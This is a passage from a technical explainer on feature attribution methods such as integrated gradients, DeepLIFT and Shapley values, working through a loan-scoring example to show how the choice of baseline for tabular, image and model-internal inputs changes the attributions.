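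- DeepLIFT has no nonlinear units to deal with, so the multiplier is the weight of 50.
- For the Shapley value, switching income from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 points whatever the order.

History gets 0 and debt gets −2 in the same way. Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for a baseline of zero, and the algebra is the same for any other baseline. So when methods that share a baseline disagree, the cause must be curvature or interaction in the model.

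Occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all assign a feature the same amount when its effect is separate from those of the other features, however curved that effect is. For the lender who ignores income above 0.55, all four give the applicant's income the correct +2.5. The gradient version gives 0 because it relies on the slope at the applicant's income, which is zero.

These four methods differ in how they handle interactions between features. Deng and colleagues show this by expanding the model into terms that involve one feature and terms that involve several. For x₁·x₂², expanded around the input (1, 1), the difference of 1 consists of 1 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and −1 for the two together. Occlusion leaves out the joint part, so its contributions total 2. Shapley values divide the −1 equally between the features, so each gets 1/2.

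Integrated gradients splits each joint term between the features in proportion to their exponents. The −1 is the sum of two joint terms. The first contributes −2, and both features have exponent 1 in it, so each receives −1. The second contributes +1, and x₁ has exponent 1 and x₂ has exponent 2 in it, so x₁ receives 1/3 and x₂ receives 2/3. The totals are 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 1/3 for x₁ and 1 − 1 + 2/3 = 2/3 for x₂.

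Deng and colleagues hold that an attribution should divide each joint term among the features in it and no others. This principle rules out occlusion, but Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy it, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients from a list of axioms, which are properties that they think any method should have. They consider tests on data unreliable, because a bad result may be the fault of the model, of the altered inputs or of the explanation. Their list includes completeness and these four:

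- Implementation invariance: if two models give the same output for every input, their contributions are the same.
- Dummy: a feature that the model ignores gets zero. (Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b).)
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal contributions.

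The list also includes Sensitivity, which requires that a feature get some credit if it is the only one that changed and the output changed too. Sundararajan and colleagues say that Sensitivity follows from completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrects them, since this is true for integrated gradients but not for every method. Completeness fixes only the total credit, so a method could satisfy it by giving the whole difference in output to a feature that hasn't changed. Sarpong and Commey still make the general claim in 2026.

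Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives a method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. The case for integrated gradients is that it uses the straight line, the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. But an average over several paths can satisfy all these axioms too. The Shapley value, for example, averages over the n! paths that change one of the n features at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this and call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

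*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses an axiom about signs called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no contribution be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input, whichever features move first. All methods that average contributions over paths that never turn back, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, satisfy this axiom.

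Sundararajan and Najmi report incorrect Shapley values for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. At (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), they give 2.5 and −1.5, and explain the negative value by saying that x₂ acts to decrease the minimum. But raising either number from its baseline never lowers the minimum, so neither Shapley value can be negative. By their own formula, both are 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched from their baseline values.

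Their comparison of the two methods is still useful. Integrated gradients satisfies the standard axioms for Shapley values, which are dummy, linearity, symmetry and completeness. Both methods also have affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's unit or zero point doesn't change the attributions as long as the baseline changes with it. (Gradient × input lacks this property, as the debt column showed.) Because Shapley values and integrated gradients share all these properties, Sundararajan and Najmi need one further axiom for each method to distinguish them.

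Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its contribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is smaller. If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but x₂ is now smaller and the contribution of x₁ drops to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for the same change.

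Integrated gradients also satisfies the proportionality axiom, which requires contributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, matching the 5-to-1 ratio of the features' values, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

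For explanations to loan applicants, demand monotonicity seems the more valuable of the two, because someone whose income has gone up would be confused to see its contribution go down. But Shapley values have the practical drawback of requiring outputs for mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. With a black baseline for images, these mixtures are pictures with some pixels blacked out, whereas integrated gradients needs only darker versions of the whole picture.

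These axioms all take the input and baseline as given and restrict how a method may divide the difference between the two outputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns the two features 1/2 and 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with the baseline (1, 0). The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions satisfy every axiom.

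The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP also leaves the choice of baseline open, because it applies only once someone has decided which output represents a missing feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the choices in use, including some based on conditional averages of the data, lead to very different contributions. A claim that a method is the only one with certain good properties is therefore no evidence that its baseline is sensible.

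### Predicting what happens when several features go

Someone who sees contributions of +5 and +3 may expect the output to fall by 8 if both features return to their baseline values. Ancona and colleagues turned this expectation into a test called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the contributions add up to the drop in output when all n features are set to their baseline values. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

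They prove that the methods they studied satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear. They studied occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and an older method related to DeepLIFT, but not Shapley values. The example shows why no other way of assigning one number to each feature could do better. Removing x₁ from x₁·x₂² lowers the output by 1, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. Each contribution would have to be 1, but the two would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible.

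The obstacle to predicting removals is interaction between features rather than nonlinearity itself. The function x₁ + x₂² is nonlinear, but its features don't interact, and occlusion correctly predicts the drop from every removal at (1, 1), which is 1 for either feature and 2 for both. Part of the proof assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of interacting features, which is false for this function. The theorem still holds as a claim about all the methods together, because gradient × input gives 1 and 2 here and predicts a drop of 3 instead of 2 when both features are removed.

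Since exact predictions are impossible for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close the methods come. For a given input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, zeroed all the features in each set and recorded the change in output. They calculated the correlation between these changes and the sums of the contributions of the features in each set. They repeated this for n from 1 to about 80% of the features, and averaged over a thousand inputs from each data set. The models were several small networks for handwritten digits, one for small colour photographs, two for the sentiment of film reviews, and Inception V3, a large image classifier of the time.

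Occlusion did best for small sets of features and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features. On a shallow film-review network that was almost linear, all the methods agreed and predicted the effect of nearly every removal.

Ancona and colleagues reported in 2017 that all the gradient-based methods had low accuracy in predicting the sign of a contribution on Inception V3, and that this produced heatmaps full of fine-grained noise. The result needs some qualification. The test measures correlation, which also falls when the signs are right but the sizes are wrong. It also "removed" pixels by turning them mid-grey, which left random grey dots that photographs rarely contain. Even so, a user of these heatmaps would have had little reason to trust the colour of a single pixel.

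### Signs in language models

Later work on language models also finds that direction is harder to get right than size. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested the two separately on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's internal state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

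To check the explanations, the researchers raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The size of the averaged contributions had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. The correlations for direction were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

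The difference between slopes and contributions probably explains much of this. Raising a feature tests its slope, and a linear probe's weight is a slope, but the sign of a contribution also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the baseline. If one averages a feature's contribution over many reviews, using a background sample from the same collection, the contributions from values above and below the baseline nearly cancel, and the sign of the average is mostly due to chance.

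The contributions for individual reviews were a fairer test, in which Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off instead of raising them. Among the active features, the correlation with direction was positive but weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for a small neural network. The explanations concerned the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models.

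*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) covers much larger models, some with 70 billion parameters, but tests whether an explanation of one language model also holds for another. It deletes sentences from the text of yes-or-no questions and compares the effects across models. The size of the change in a model's internal state correlated strongly between models (r² = 0.86), but its direction, towards or away from the answer, correlated much less (r² = 0.20). When single words were deleted instead, agreement in direction almost disappeared. A sign computed on a small open model is therefore weak evidence about the sign for a different, closed model.

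Neither paper repeats the Inception V3 test on a large modern model, so they don't show whether gradient methods now get the sign right more often. A user can check a single feature by setting it to its baseline value and running the model again. If the output rises even though the reported contribution is positive, the cause may be an interaction with other features or a poor approximation. In that case, the sign doesn't indicate how removing that feature alone would change the output.

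## Choosing a baseline for tabular data

A signed contribution helps explain why a model gave one output rather than another, where the other output is the one the model gives at the baseline. The user should therefore choose a baseline that gives a useful comparison. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that one can't say how far an input is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should have been instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from completeness. Because the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a user who changes the baseline x′ is asking a different question.

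Here is the refused applicant, at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) with 55 points, against three baselines:

| Baseline (income, history, debt) | Baseline's score | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 20 | +30 | +15 | −10 | +35 |
| Average applicant (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 52 | +5 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| Applicant who just passed (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | 65 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 |

The formula and the applicant stay the same, but the contribution of income goes from +30 to −5. All three figures are correct. An income of 0.6 is much more than zero, slightly more than average, and less than the income of the person who barely passed. Only the comparison with that person addresses the refusal, because its total is the 10 points that the applicant lacked. If a lender used the all-zero figures in a refusal letter, the letter would present income as the applicant's great strength, because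 those figures compare the applicant with someone who earns nothing.

### How far a contribution moves

For a linear model, the effect of a new baseline follows from the formula for a contribution, weight × (value − baseline value). If the baseline value moves by d, the contribution becomes

weight × (value − baseline value − d) = old contribution − weight × d

so it changes by −weight × d. Going from the average applicant to the one who just passed raises the baseline's income by 0.2 and its history by 0.1, and leaves debt alone. The contributions therefore change by −10, −3 and 0, which turns +5, 0 and −2 into −5, −3 and −2.

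The shift does not depend on the applicant's own value, so a new baseline changes everyone's income contribution by the same amount. Someone with an income of 0.8 gets 10 points more for income than the refused applicant, whatever the baseline. A new baseline therefore doesn't change the difference between two people on one feature, but it can change the signs and ranking of the bars in one person's chart. A sign changes when the baseline passes the person's own value. The refused applicant's +5 for income would turn negative if the average income rose by more than 0.1.

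In a nonlinear model whose features don't interact, the shift is still the same for everyone but no longer proportional to d. If features interact, as in x₁·x₂, adjusting the baseline for one feature can also change the contributions of the others, so the user has to recompute all the bars.

### The candidates

| Baseline | The applicant is compared with | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | someone who has none of anything | needs no data, and makes sense where zero means absence |
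| Mean or median | a middling applicant | a single input that is easy to describe |
| Background sample | many applicants in turn | can consist of real people and reflects how they differ |
| Chosen group | approved applicants, say, or people of the same age | fits a specific question |
| Input with neutral output | a borderline case | the total is the distance from the pass mark |
| Nearby input with the other decision | someone similar who got the loan | leaves out large differences that have no bearing on the decision |

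Zero is often not a neutral baseline for tabular data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, uses it by default because people typically consider it neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Zero is an ordinary number of missed payments but an impossible age for an applicant. On the loan scales, zero is the worst possible income and the best possible debt, so the all-zero baseline mixes the two extremes.

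Standardising the data changes what a baseline of zero means. Many developers subtract each column's mean and divide by its spread, so a vector of zeros represents the average applicant. The software's default baseline then gives attributions of +5, 0 and −2 instead of +30, +15 and −10.

The mean and the median differ when a few people have extreme values. Suppose nine applicants have an income of 0.4 and one has an income of 1. The mean is 0.46, so each of the nine gets −3 for income, and nearly everyone appears to have a low income. With the median of 0.4 as the baseline, they get 0. The median is better if the user wants to compare someone with a typical applicant. The mean has the advantage that a linear model's output at the mean equals its average output.

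A background sample avoids describing everyone by one input. The software uses each row of the sample as a baseline and averages the contributions. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this when no single baseline is compelling. Take a sample of two past applicants, at (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.6):

| Refused applicant compared with | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past applicant with 43 points | +15 | +3 | −6 | +12 |
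| The past applicant with 61 points | −5 | −3 | +2 | −6 |
| Average of the two comparisons | +5 | 0 | −2 | +3 |

The averages match those for the average applicant because the formula is linear. But each of the three features changes sign between the two comparisons, and the 0 for history is the average of +3 and −3. Software that shows only the averages hides these changes, so the spread is worth plotting too.

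The sample also takes more computing time, because the model runs once per row for each set of features, so 100 rows require 100 times as many runs as a single baseline. Grouping the rows into clusters and using the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, can save time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes this option in Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, and cautions that changing the background dataset changes the quantity that the software estimates. Cluster centres are also averages, so they bring back the problem of baselines that match no real person.

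Attributions can also depend on which data points are in the sample, even points far from the one being explained. *VARSHAP* (2025) used SHAP to explain the same data point with two datasets that differed only in a region far from that point. Both features had positive contributions with the original dataset, but with the altered one, one feature's contribution grew and the other's turned negative. The pattern was much the same for trained neural networks and for the known formulas behind the data, so training did not cause it. *VARSHAP* calls this an inherent flaw of SHAP.

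If the lender takes over a bank with wealthier customers and the average income rises to 0.7, the refused applicant's attribution for income changes from +5 to −5. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the user wants to know. The applicant's income really is below the new average, but a user who thinks the bars describe how the model behaves around this applicant would be misled, because the bars also depend on people who are nothing like the applicant.

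A local background excludes those people. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests this approach on the Lorenz-63 system, a small three-equation model of chaotic weather. For each state, it draws the replacement values from other real states nearby. The explanation then covers small, realistic departures from the present state, so it is close to what a slope measures. The paper compares this baseline with the mean to show how much the explanation changes, but doesn't recommend it over the mean.

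For a refused applicant, the average of a chosen group can be a more useful baseline than the average of the whole population, but the group has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the average approved applicant is at (0.8, 0.7, 0.3) and has 75 points. The contributions are then −10, −6 and −4, which explain a gap of 20 points, although the applicant needed only 10 more to pass. Somebody near the pass mark is a more informative baseline for explaining the refusal. Sundararajan and Najmi add that a baseline can share the applicant's values on features that nobody can change, such as age, so that these features get a contribution of zero. They also acknowledge that users have to do extra mental work to choose a baseline and keep it in mind.

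### Categories, and averages that describe nobody

Suppose the lender adds 10 points for owning a home, stored as 1 for owners and 0 for tenants, and 40% of applicants are owners. With the mean, 0.4, as the baseline, a linear formula gives an owner +6 and a tenant −4, the same as if the software had compared each of them with every applicant and averaged the results. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.4 as a tenant, so owners get +10 and tenants 0, although the tree and the linear formula give every real applicant the same score.

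Codes with more than two values are riskier to average. If 1 means tenant, 2 means owner and 3 means living with parents, averaging the codes for a tenant and someone who lives with their parents gives the code for an owner. The most common category is a safer single baseline, and a background sample of real rows is safer still.

If the table has a separate yes-or-no column for each category, the software should switch those columns together to avoid impossible combinations. Developers often drop one of the columns, because a person with zeros in all the others must belong to the remaining category. An all-zero baseline then compares everyone with whichever category the developer happened to drop. For example, if the categories are regions, the other regions all get positive contributions when the dropped region has the lowest scores, and negative ones when it has the highest.

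Even when every column is an ordinary number, the average can be a combination of values that nobody has. For example, a lender's customers may be mostly students with low income and little debt or homeowners with high income and large debts, with nobody in between. The linear loan formula still works at that average, but a nonlinear model may behave differently there than it does for any real customer.

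### When the mean and the sample disagree

Consider a score for the share of a credit-card limit that a customer uses:

f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

The score is 0 for an unused card, rises to 1 when the customer uses half the limit, and falls back to 0 at the full limit. A customer who uses 75% of the limit (x = 0.75) scores 0.75.

Suppose half of the other customers are at 0 and half are at 1. They all score 0, so using any one of them as the baseline gives this customer a contribution of +0.75, and the average contribution over the sample is also +0.75. The sample mean is 0.5, where the score is 1, so using the mean as the baseline gives a contribution of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

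The customer's card use counts in their favour when the baseline is any actual customer, but against them when the baseline is the mean of those customers. Both numbers are arithmetically correct, but the mean is half the limit, which no customer uses. The positive number is therefore the one to report to someone who asks how they compare with other customers. The negative number would be useful if they asked how far they are from the best possible value.

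The gap between the two contributions is the model's output for the mean input minus its average output over the sample, here 1 − 0 = 1. A user can therefore check any model quickly by running it on the average row and comparing the result with the average of its outputs. If they are far apart, the mean is a poor substitute for the sample. Close agreement is less conclusive in a model with many features, because errors in different features can cancel.

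The attributions also depend on whether the software takes whole rows from the sample or fills each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function x₁·x₂ and data in which half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output over these rows is 0.5, so the Shapley values for the input (1, 1) add up to 0.5, or 1/4 for each feature. Shuffling each column separately adds the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average output to 0.25 and raises the total to 0.75, or 3/8 for each feature. Whole rows are preferable unless there is a reason to treat the features as unrelated.

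### Replacing features independently or conditionally

To compute Shapley values with a background sample, the software needs an output for each set S of features that are "present", meaning that they have the applicant's values. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

- Independent replacement takes the absent values from all the rows in the sample, whatever the applicant's present values are. The output for S is the average of f(applicant's values on S, row's values elsewhere).
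- Conditional replacement uses only rows that agree with the applicant on the features in S. The output for S is the average of f over those rows.

Independent replacement is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional replacement is also called "observational". "Independent" here means only that the replacement values for absent features don't depend on the values of the present ones. The replacement values can still all come from the same row. The two approaches generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated.

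Janzing and colleagues show why the choice of baseline matters with a very simple model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, with half the rows at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). For example, x₁ could represent owning a home and x₂ having home insurance, which the model never uses. The average output is 1/2 and the output for a person at (1, 1) is 1, so the attributions divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

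With conditional replacement, fixing insurance leaves only homeowners, so the output rises from 1/2 to 1. Insurance therefore gets 1/2 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes second, or 1/4 on average. Home ownership gets the other 1/4. With independent replacement, fixing insurance doesn't affect ownership, so the output stays at 1/2. Insurance gets 0 and ownership gets the whole 1/2.

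Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a serious defect that conditional replacement can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If a fairness rule forbids a lender to use some feature and the lender complies, an auditor may still see a contribution from that feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model was trained on data from 442 patients and used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement gave nonzero contributions to the other seven, while Shapley values with a single baseline gave them zero.

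Sundararajan and Najmi also show that exact matching fails when few rows share a value. Suppose no other applicant has exactly the refused applicant's income, history or debt. Whichever feature comes first, the only matching row is the applicant's own, so that feature gets the entire 3-point lead over the average. Averaged over all orders, the contributions are +1, +1 and +1, whatever the weights in the formula. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data likewise gave all ten features equal contributions. Accepting rows that nearly match avoids the problem, but the contributions then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold.

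Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement by arguing that an attribution should explain the computer program, whose inputs cause its output. Someone can change one input and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding facts about a person always occur together. Independent replacement calculates the effect of such an intervention without knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

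The original SHAP paper defined its values with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the values should have been defined with independent replacement, and that approximating conditional replacement more closely makes SHAP worse. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) lists independent replacement as the default in Kernel SHAP. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further than Janzing and colleagues and calls conditional replacement fundamentally flawed whenever features are correlated, because it treats correlation as causation.

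The main objection to independent replacement is that it can create impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists this among the important differences from conditional replacement.

Some researchers also see credit for unused features as an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces this view to work on indirect influence, where a model may rely on a feature through others that predict it. For example, if a lender drops ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity, conditional replacement would still give ethnicity some credit.

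Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. Independent replacement is true to the model, and conditional replacement is true to the data. For a linear model, independent replacement gives weight × (value − mean), the same rule as in the loan example. The paper's example of conditional replacement uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a mean of 0 for every feature. If the features are uncorrelated, the contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation r, the paper's formula gives 2 + r/2 for x₂ and 3 − r/2 for x₃. As r approaches 1, both contributions approach 2.5, even though x₃ has a larger weight in the model.

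The researchers used health data on 25,535 people to show that features a model doesn't use can receive credit. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, and it received no credit under independent replacement. Under conditional replacement it did receive credit, and the other features received less than when body mass index was left out of the explanation. Contributions under conditional replacement therefore depend on which unused columns the user includes.

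Chen and colleagues then tried both approaches on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set as many as ten of them to their means in that order, and recorded how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with independent replacement. This was almost bound to happen, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's contribution under independent replacement is exactly the change from setting it to its mean. The test confirms that independent replacement describes the model, but it doesn't show that applicants could make these changes.

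The second task was to find genes that influence a drug's effect. The researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by independent Shapley values, because a gene the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with one it had kept. Independent Shapley values were more useful for this task when the researchers instead fitted an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features.

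The gene study is a good reason to keep conditional replacement for some uses, although *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* rejects it altogether. A biologist deciding which genes to test next does not particularly care which of several equally good models the software fitted. Independent replacement is the better choice for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant is subject to one specific model. A lender that wants to know whether postcode stands in for ethnicity can test directly how well its features predict ethnicity, an alternative that Chen and colleagues mention.

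### Does the baseline's output have to be neutral?

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017, they advised developers to check that the model's score for the baseline is near zero and that the baseline conveys a complete absence of signal. If that score, f(x′), is close to zero, the contributions add up to roughly f(x), so people can read them as shares of the output without thinking about the baseline. A score near zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the microscope.

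For the loan formula, the two recommendations conflict. The applicant with no income, history or debt comes closest to an absence of signal, but scores 20. The only applicant who scores 0 has no income, no history and maximum debt, which is not an absence of signal. Against that baseline, the refused applicant gets +30, +15 and +10. These add up to the full 55 points, but a debt of 0.5 now appears as an advantage. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with the function x + 1, whose output at zero is 1.

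In a yes-or-no decision, "neutral" could also mean an output on the boundary between the two answers, which is a probability of 0.5 for many classifiers and 65 points for the lender. The two meanings can give contributions opposite signs. The refused applicant's three contributions are all positive when measured from a score of 0, but all negative when measured from the applicant who barely passed.

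Neutrality in either sense may leave many baselines to choose from. Liu and colleagues use x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and warn that picking one of these could bias the attributions. Their example doesn't show any bias, however, since a function with a single feature assigns the whole output to that feature whichever of the three one picks. At x = 4, for instance, the contribution is 6 in all three cases. With several features the danger is real:

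| Baseline with 65 points | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.45) | −15 | +6 | −1 | −10 |

Choosing a baseline with a neutral output fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Liu and colleagues address this by averaging over a set of baselines made by mixing the input with a default input, though someone must still choose the default.

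In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a neutral input that lies on the decision boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the input being explained. Choosing the closest point ensures that the straight line used by integrated gradients doesn't cross the boundary between the two inputs. They say such a crossing would make the averaged slopes unreliable.

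Their algorithm finds points on the boundary by starting from an input and checking which class the model predicts. It moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5, and repeats this until the probability is close enough to 0.5. Since it always moves towards real examples, it stays among them, although a point between two clusters may still not resemble any real example. In two-feature tests, the points it found matched the boundary located by an exact method. All the data were synthetic, including simulated brain images with 5,290 features.

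For the refused applicant, the closest input with 65 points is about (0.73, 0.58, 0.45), and the contributions are −6.58, −2.37 and −1.05. All three are negative because the shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in the direction that brings the score closer to it. For the same reason, every contribution to an accepted applicant's score is positive. There are exceptions in strongly curved models, where the slopes can change direction on the way. Morasso and colleagues explain the class that the model chose, so their contributions come out positive. To recover the direction, they look separately at the two factors of each contribution, the average slope and the difference from the baseline. For income, these are +50 and −0.13, so more income raises the score, and the applicant has 0.13 less than the baseline.

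A weakness of this rule is that, in a linear model, an applicant's values can change the total without changing how it is divided among the features. When the closest boundary point lies within the scales, each feature's share of the total is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the loan, every such applicant gets 66% for income, 24% for history and 11% for debt. Someone with a low income and an excellent history, at (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), gets the same percentages as the refused applicant, and a negative contribution for the excellent history.

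"Closest" also depends on the units. If income ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would be 25, and the shares would be 32%, 47% and 21%, putting history ahead of income. A user of this rule first has to decide what difference in income counts as the same distance as a given difference in debt.

By contrast, Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that the input alone should determine the baseline, and they call the near-zero rule incorrect. Their evidence is a network that finds objects in images and reports each object's class and the coordinates of a box. The network still produces boxes and class scores when the input is completely black, so no single input has a neutral value for every output. They suspect that the rule seemed to work in 2017 because image classifiers use a final step that pushes the probabilities of most classes towards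 zero. In their view, any input can be the baseline as long as the user reads the contributions as an explanation of the difference between two outputs.

Cui and Fan are right that the calculation doesn't require a baseline with a neutral output, since completeness holds for any baseline. But the 2017 advice was meant to make the numbers easy to read, and it does that where a natural baseline with a score near zero exists. Cui and Fan prefer all-zero inputs because people see an image as a departure from black, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a column of ages.

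When explaining a refusal, a lender should also consider the model's output for the baseline. The average applicant is a reasonable input, but the model would refuse that applicant too, so the comparison wouldn't explain why this applicant was refused rather than approved. The lender should choose an input that makes sense as a comparison, run the model on it, and check that the difference between the two outputs is the one the applicant is asking about. It should then print the baseline's score beside the attribution bars, as in 65 − 5 − 3 − 2 = 55, where 65 is the baseline's score and 55 is the applicant's.

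## Choosing a baseline for images, text and model internals

The absence of a missed payment can be recorded as 0, but no number represents the absence of a pixel, a word or a unit inside a network. Every pixel has some brightness, and black is a colour like any other. Removing a word from a sentence produces a different sentence, which may be ungrammatical. A unit in the middle of a network may output 0 for one input and 3 for another, and neither value means that the unit is missing. Anyone explaining such a model therefore has to replace the removed part with a substitute, and the model's output reflects both the removal and the substitute.

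### Black pixels and black baselines

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel's contribution is therefore 0, however much the model relies on that pixel. A very dark pixel with a brightness of 0.05 gets a contribution equal to a twentieth of its average slope.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the effect of the baseline using a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a killer whale. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale get no credit, and any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, but with an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the predicted risk.

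A model with two input pixels is enough to compare the baselines. Black is 0, white is 1, and the score is the right pixel minus the left, so a dark object on the left of a light background scores high. The image (0, 1) scores 1.

| Baseline | Pixels | Baseline's score | Black pixel | White pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
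| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| One random image | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Most distant image | (1, 0) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Black, white and mid-grey baselines all have a score of 0, so requiring a neutral output doesn't determine which one to use. Yet the black pixel gets none of the credit with a black baseline, all of it with a white one and half with mid-grey. The equal split looks right because the model responds to contrast, but mid-grey is no safer in general, since it would give no credit to a mid-grey object.

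### Blur, noise and other photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for baselines without this blindness, using Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with over 80% accuracy. Their pictures show the absolute value of each pixel's contribution, so a bright pixel may have lowered the score.

The most distant image replaces each pixel with whichever extreme is further away, so bright pixels turn black and dark ones turn white. Every pixel differs from its baseline, but the result is a crude negative of the photograph in which the whale is still easy to recognise, so the baseline no longer represents a lack of information. In the two-pixel model, this baseline scores −1 and the image scores 1, so the contributions add up to 2, more than the image's own score.

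A blurred copy removes detail in a way that looks natural to people. Fong and Vedaldi had already used blurring to delete parts of images. But blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the edge of the whale gets credit, while the middle of a large black patch stays black and gets almost none. For models that answer questions about pictures, *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) still reports a better balance of results with blur than with an all-zero image or random noise.

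A random noise baseline isn't biased toward any colour or edge, but in any one noise image, some pixels will be close to the original by chance and so get little credit. This leaves specks in the explanation that would appear elsewhere with a different noise image.

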